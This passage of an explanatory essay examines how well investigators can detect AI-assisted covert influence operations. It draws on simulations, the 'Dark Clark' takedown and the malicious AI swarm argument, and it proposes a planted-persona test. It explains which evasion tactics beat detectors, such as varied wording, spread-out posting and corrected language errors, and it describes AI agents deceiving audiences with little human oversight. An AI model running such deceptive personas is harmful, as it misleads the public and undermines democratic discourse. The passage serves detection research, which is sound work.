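Antonakaki and Ioannidis also checked how closely their simulated crowd resembled the real one. An open Chinese model, Qwen2.5-72B, simulated 100 real channels, using only what those channels had posted from March to May 2025, through the following three months of news. The model was not told in advance about the war between Iran and Israel that began on 13 June. The simulated channels' daily attention to the conflict followed the real pattern fairly closely, with a correlation of 0.86, against 0.64 for a simple formula. But on the first day of the war,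 the real channels posted 10.6 times as much about the conflict as on a typical day of the week before, while the simulated ones posted only 2.2 times as much. A classifier could also tell simulated posts from real ones with an AUC of 0.96.

The simulated crowd's channels were so alike that even the comparison of meaning dropped to an AUC of about 0.6, so its results are weak evidence about today's platforms. Antonakaki and Ioannidis think channels on real platforms could also become more alike as more people write with chatbots.

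The results from the real data are more useful, but they apply only to detectors that compare content and timing. The invented channels had two weeks of history, whereas real operators often use old accounts. The detectors did not use joining dates, network addresses or anything from other platforms. The test also covered only public channels in English and Russian.

BotSim, an earlier simulation, concerned single accounts. It created a botnet run by a language model, and bot detectors trained on older datasets were less accurate on it, probably because they had learned patterns typical of older bots, such as repetitive text. Published figures on AI-run bots vary widely for the same reason. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* lists studies from 2019 to 2024, including one in which a detector was over 98% accurate and another in which up to 29.6% of bots improved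 with a language model escaped detection. Each figure describes one collection of bots, and neither collection came from an operator trying to remain hidden for years.

### Operations with no second account to compare

Even a perfect cross-platform comparison would miss some operations, because their personas leave too little to compare. Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that ran from 2014 to 2020, is the best-known example. Graphika found more than 2,500 pieces of its content, in seven languages, on over 300 websites and forums. The operators typically opened an account, posted one article or forged document, and abandoned it. These accounts had no pattern of posting times, no older posts and hardly any biography.

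Investigators connected these accounts through shared features, such as forged documents, recurring themes and mistakes typical of Russian speakers. A language model could now correct those mistakes. Using new accounts limited the operation's reach, however, because they had no followers, and almost none of its stories attracted attention. The main exception was a set of apparently genuine documents on trade talks between Britain and the United States, which became an issue in the 2019 British election.

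Other personas last for years but stay on one platform. Meliorator's bots existed only on X, and the Zurich accounts only on Reddit. An investigator can still check such a persona's location label, posting times and old posts against its biography, but has no second account to compare them with. Staying on one platform makes a persona somewhat less credible, since many real people use several. Many others don't, so the absence of a second account is weak evidence that a persona is fake.

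### "Dark Clark" and the people who were real

Real people working for a hidden sponsor are even harder to detect. In October 2026, OpenAI exposed a Russian operation in Latin America that it named "Dark Clark", after Mia Clark, an AI-generated persona who supposedly led a think tank called the Social Research Center. Antoniuk reports that the centre presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. It hired local people to do the research, and OpenAI found no sign that they knew Russians were behind it.

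A check of the staff would have found real names and careers, and accounts that agreed with one another. Much of the centre's published work was original research by these employees, so a search for copied or AI-written text would also have found little. Only Mia Clark could have failed a persona check, and a think tank's director can plausibly have a thin online history.

Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, writes that the operators used ChatGPT to produce reports that discussed employees' wages and decisions to hire and fire. OpenAI concluded from these reports that the Russians probably ran the centre and did not merely observe it or work for it. The company could not name the organisation responsible, though the operators asked about Politology, a successor to the Wagner mercenary group's influence network, far more often than about any other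 Russian organisation.

The operation also forged audio recordings. One purportedly captured the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador insulting Ecuadorians. In another, released during protests in Bolivia in May 2026, a supposed employee of the state water company claimed that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied it. In March, fact-checkers in Ecuador had already dealt with a false video about recruitment for the war in Ukraine. In both countries the public learned that a story was false months before OpenAI published who was behind it. Fact-checkers can show that a story is false without identifying its operator or finding any inconsistency in the personas that spread it.

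### The case for malicious swarms

The pessimistic view is that operations like these are the clumsy ones and that better ones are already at work or soon will be. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, give its fullest statement. The 22 authors include computer scientists, psychologists and the Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that

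- keep persistent identities and memories;
- pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content;
- adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond;
- need little human oversight;
- can work across platforms.

Their argument about detection is that investigators usually look for accounts that are too similar to be independent, and agents that write in different voices and post at different times would not show that similarity. The agents could also test many versions of a message, keep the ones that work, and stay in a community long enough to change what its members regard as normal opinion. Detection would then become an arms race in which defenders can make attacks harder but not catch everyone.

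TeleTwin supports part of this argument, since varied wording and spread-out posting defeated the detectors that rely on copying and timing. It also counts against the strongest version, because agents that pushed one message four times a day were easy to find by the meaning of that message. Agents with a shared goal have to promote something in common, which becomes more visible the more they promote it.

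Schroeder and colleagues call their predicted harms conditional and separate documented trends from projections. Evidence of complete swarms is still limited. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which covers the risks in Africa, finds that memory, planning and consistent personas are already emerging, but that nobody has shown fully autonomous networks to be in wide use. It also distinguishes swarms from the human-directed synthetic personas that most takedown reports describe.

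### What small audiences can show

The optimistic view is based on the limited reach of known operations. During Russia's campaign on Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues also cite this result, but as an example of the limits of human labour that AI may remove. Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations at OpenAI, said in June 2025 that the operations the company had found were mostly disrupted early and did not reach large audiences, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025). Two Six Technologies' data on X also showed little engagement with the typical inauthentic account.

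Johnson reports that few of the campaigns OpenAI tracks rise above Category One or Two on the Breakout Scale. But at least six of the cases OpenAI published in 2026 reached Category Three or higher, with "Dark Clark" rated highest at Category Five. These higher ratings may reflect which cases OpenAI thought worth publishing. A campaign can also score higher by getting an article into the press, whether or not anyone reads it. "Trolling Stone" reached Category Four that way, although OpenAI found that its Facebook posts typically drew fewer than ten reactions.

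The small audiences of detected operations support the conclusion that fluent text does not by itself attract readers, but they do not show that undetected operations are small. Early detection partly explains the low figures, because an operation that investigators stop in its first month has had little time to grow. Large audiences bring more scrutiny, so an undetected operation with an enormous audience is less likely than one with a modest audience. But the Reddit accounts changed dozens of minds without a large following, and nobody who read them complained of AI. None of this evidence gives the share of coherent personas that investigators catch, which is the number missing from the table of two situations.

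### A test with planted personas

Researchers could measure the undetected share by planting personas and asking investigators to find them. For example, they could recruit 600 real volunteers and invent 60 people, each with accounts on three platforms. Some of the invented people would be human-run, some AI-written and some AI-run. The volunteers would have to include emigrants, night workers, VPN users and people who write with a chatbot, because investigators are most likely to accuse them wrongly.

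Investigators would receive the accounts in batches without knowing how many were fake. They would first link the accounts, then record a probability after each comparison of location, timing, style and history. This would produce measured likelihood ratios. For example, if 24 of the 60 invented people and 30 of the 600 volunteers showed a location conflict, the ratio would be 40% divided by 5%, or 8. Separate results for each type of persona would show how much each signal weakens when a model writes the posts or runs the accounts.

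Even 600 volunteers would leave the false positive rate uncertain. If investigators accused none of them, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.5%, by a standard rule that divides three by the number of people tested. If 1 account in 200 is fake, that rate would mean about one false accusation for every fake persona caught. A platform would need a much larger test before using the method to suspend people automatically.

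Consent is the main practical difficulty. Everyone on a private copy of a social network could agree to take part, as on the Notre Dame server. But private servers cannot reproduce account age, purchased accounts or the traces that real logins leave. Tests on real platforms would need the companies' cooperation and accounts that interact only with volunteers. Investigators who know they are being tested may also look harder than usual. Airports deal with this by adding images of fake weapons to the X-rays that screeners check during ordinary shifts. Investigators could similarly agree in advance that some of the cases they receive over a year will be planted.

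The result would depend on how well the researchers imitated real operators. A university team with a modest budget would probably build weaker personas than a state agency that can buy old accounts and wait for years, so the share that investigators caught would be closer to an upper limit than to a typical detection rate.
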